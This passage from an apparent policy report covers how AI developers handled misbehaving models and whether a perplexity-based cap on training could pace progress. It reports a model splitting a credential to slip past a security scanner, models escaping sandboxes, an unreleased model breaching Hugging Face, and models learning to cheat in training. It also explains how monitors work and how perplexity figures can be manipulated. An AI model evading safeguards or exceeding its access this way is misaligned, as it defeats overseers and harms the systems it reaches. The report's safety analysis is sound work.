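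In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them when the code ran, so the whole credential never appeared in the code being scanned.

Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles, so OpenAI had little reason to test what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI had wanted persistence, and the break-outs were a side effect of it. The company concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

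Tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers increasingly let a few people use a model before many do, because use reveals things that tests miss. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment to check that it would not damage the company's own systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. About six weeks after staff began using it, Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work, because it had seen how skilled the model was at hacking.

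Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its existing written rules for managing dangerous abilities, did not require this restriction. People had to decide on it after seeing the results.

OpenAI paused access to its persistent model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following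 weeks.

This is a reasonable way to fix a known fault. But OpenAI built the tests from failures it had already seen, so good results on them are weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

Staged release also assumes that the early stages are safe. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

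OpenAI had matched its safeguards to a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Some earlier forecasts were wrong too. According to CSET, researchers in a 2021 forecasting competition greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later, although the next year's forecasts were much better.

OpenAI's remedy relies less on guessing. It now monitors all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of its Sol model, which requires about 20% more computing power. The monitor samples the model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. That would have been fast enough for the model that took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, but a stronger model might take less time.

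In September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its ideal is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

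The rules OpenAI published in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, the main precaution is the sandbox. For staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors the model closely. For public release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse.

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot treat release as a trial in this way. OpenAI could withdraw its model when something went wrong, but Moonshot could not recall downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it had to decide before release how much hacking skill was acceptable.

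### A shared limit based on perplexity

These precautions apply to one company's models, and most of them depend on what people have already seen a model do. If several companies wanted to agree on how far to go before improving their safeguards, they would need a quantity they could all measure without knowing a model's abilities in advance. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity as that quantity.

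Developers can estimate a model's perplexity before training if their methods stay the same, and can measure it during training. They can do this without a list of dangerous abilities, which is useful because Pachocki does not know which ones will appear next. If he is right that surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, a fall in perplexity is a reason for caution even when nobody knows which dangerous abilities to expect.

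*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposal for developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

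There is some evidence that perplexity suits that purpose. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (LessWrong user draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower perplexity can reliably do more work without writing out their reasoning. Anyone monitoring such a model by reading its reasoning will see less of how it reaches its results. This supports a limit without requiring anyone to forecast a specific ability. The relation is not fixed, though, because changes in architecture can also increase how much a model does without writing it out.

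Limiting perplexity has an advantage over the more familiar idea of limiting computing power, which would miss gains from better training methods. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. METR's Ajeya Cotra also called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

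### How much progress a cap would leave

The main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. A company could stop at the limit and keep improving its models with reinforcement learning.

Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. At a fixed perplexity, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, developers who kept to a cap for two years would still make about one year's worth of ordinary progress. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this might be the right amount of slowing.

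The leading closed models might behave differently under a cap, and none of the developers in the sample was working under one. A company under a cap would probably move money and researchers into post-training, and progress might then continue at much more than half speed. OpenAI's history suggests this, since a cap at a log-perplexity of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o1 and o3, which were both stronger. But if post-training mostly draws out what pretraining created, as Pachocki believes, the gains might shrink once base models stopped improving, and nobody has worked under those conditions for long enough to know.

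Kaplan welcomes perplexity as one measure among several but thinks capping it alone could make models less safe. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he expects a cap to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with a way of scoring attempts) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Its earlier findings about models that learn to cheat make this a serious concern.

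He also warns that companies could make their perplexity look worse with almost no downside. If a model gives the right token a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, taking the square root of both and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 75% and 25%. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.29, but the right token is still the more likely one, and the developer can reverse the change at any time. An inspector with access to the model could detect this trick, but probably not every subtler one. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same worry. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, though easy to sabotage on a dataset known in advance.

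*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, so it can mislead even without cheating. Suppose two models each make ten predictions between two options. The first assigns the right option a probability of 80% eight times and 40% twice, for an average loss of 0.36. The second assigns it 99% nine times and 1% once, for an average loss of 0.47. The second model is right more often, but its single confident mistake raises its average loss so much that a capability cap based on perplexity would stop the first model instead.

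A smaller problem is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and makes the two companies' models harder to compare. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens would largely solve this, and OpenAI staff say that adjusting for it is easy.

### What else developers could measure

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but nobody can measure the first two until the model exists, so they lack perplexity's main advantage.

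*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. The limit would cover post-training and would not require anyone to measure ability. The difficulty is deciding which work counts. Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless work than let companies evade the rule by relabelling what they do. Stein-Perlman also prefers such limits, because a company that only refrains from building stronger models keeps discovering better ways to build them.

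Outsiders would need to check any of these limits, since the companies produce the figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company, with data access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

### Whether these measures are enough

This approach has caught important problems, which is the case for continuing it. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking skill before the public could use the model, and OpenAI found and reduced its persistent model's misconduct while few people had access. Neither company had to predict the behaviour first. OpenAI argues from its experience that limited use, close monitoring and the power to withdraw a model can make up for what tests miss.

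Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Stein-Perlman doubts that a limit would fix this, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

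Present methods seem adequate for faults that appear in limited use and are mild enough to repair afterwards, such as an unauthorised post on GitHub. They are much weaker against rare, severe ones. If a model does something disastrous once in a million sessions, 10,000 sessions of staff use have only a 1% chance of revealing it, while a popular product could reach a million sessions within a day. A limit on perplexity would give developers more time to look for such faults, but they would still need a better way to find them.
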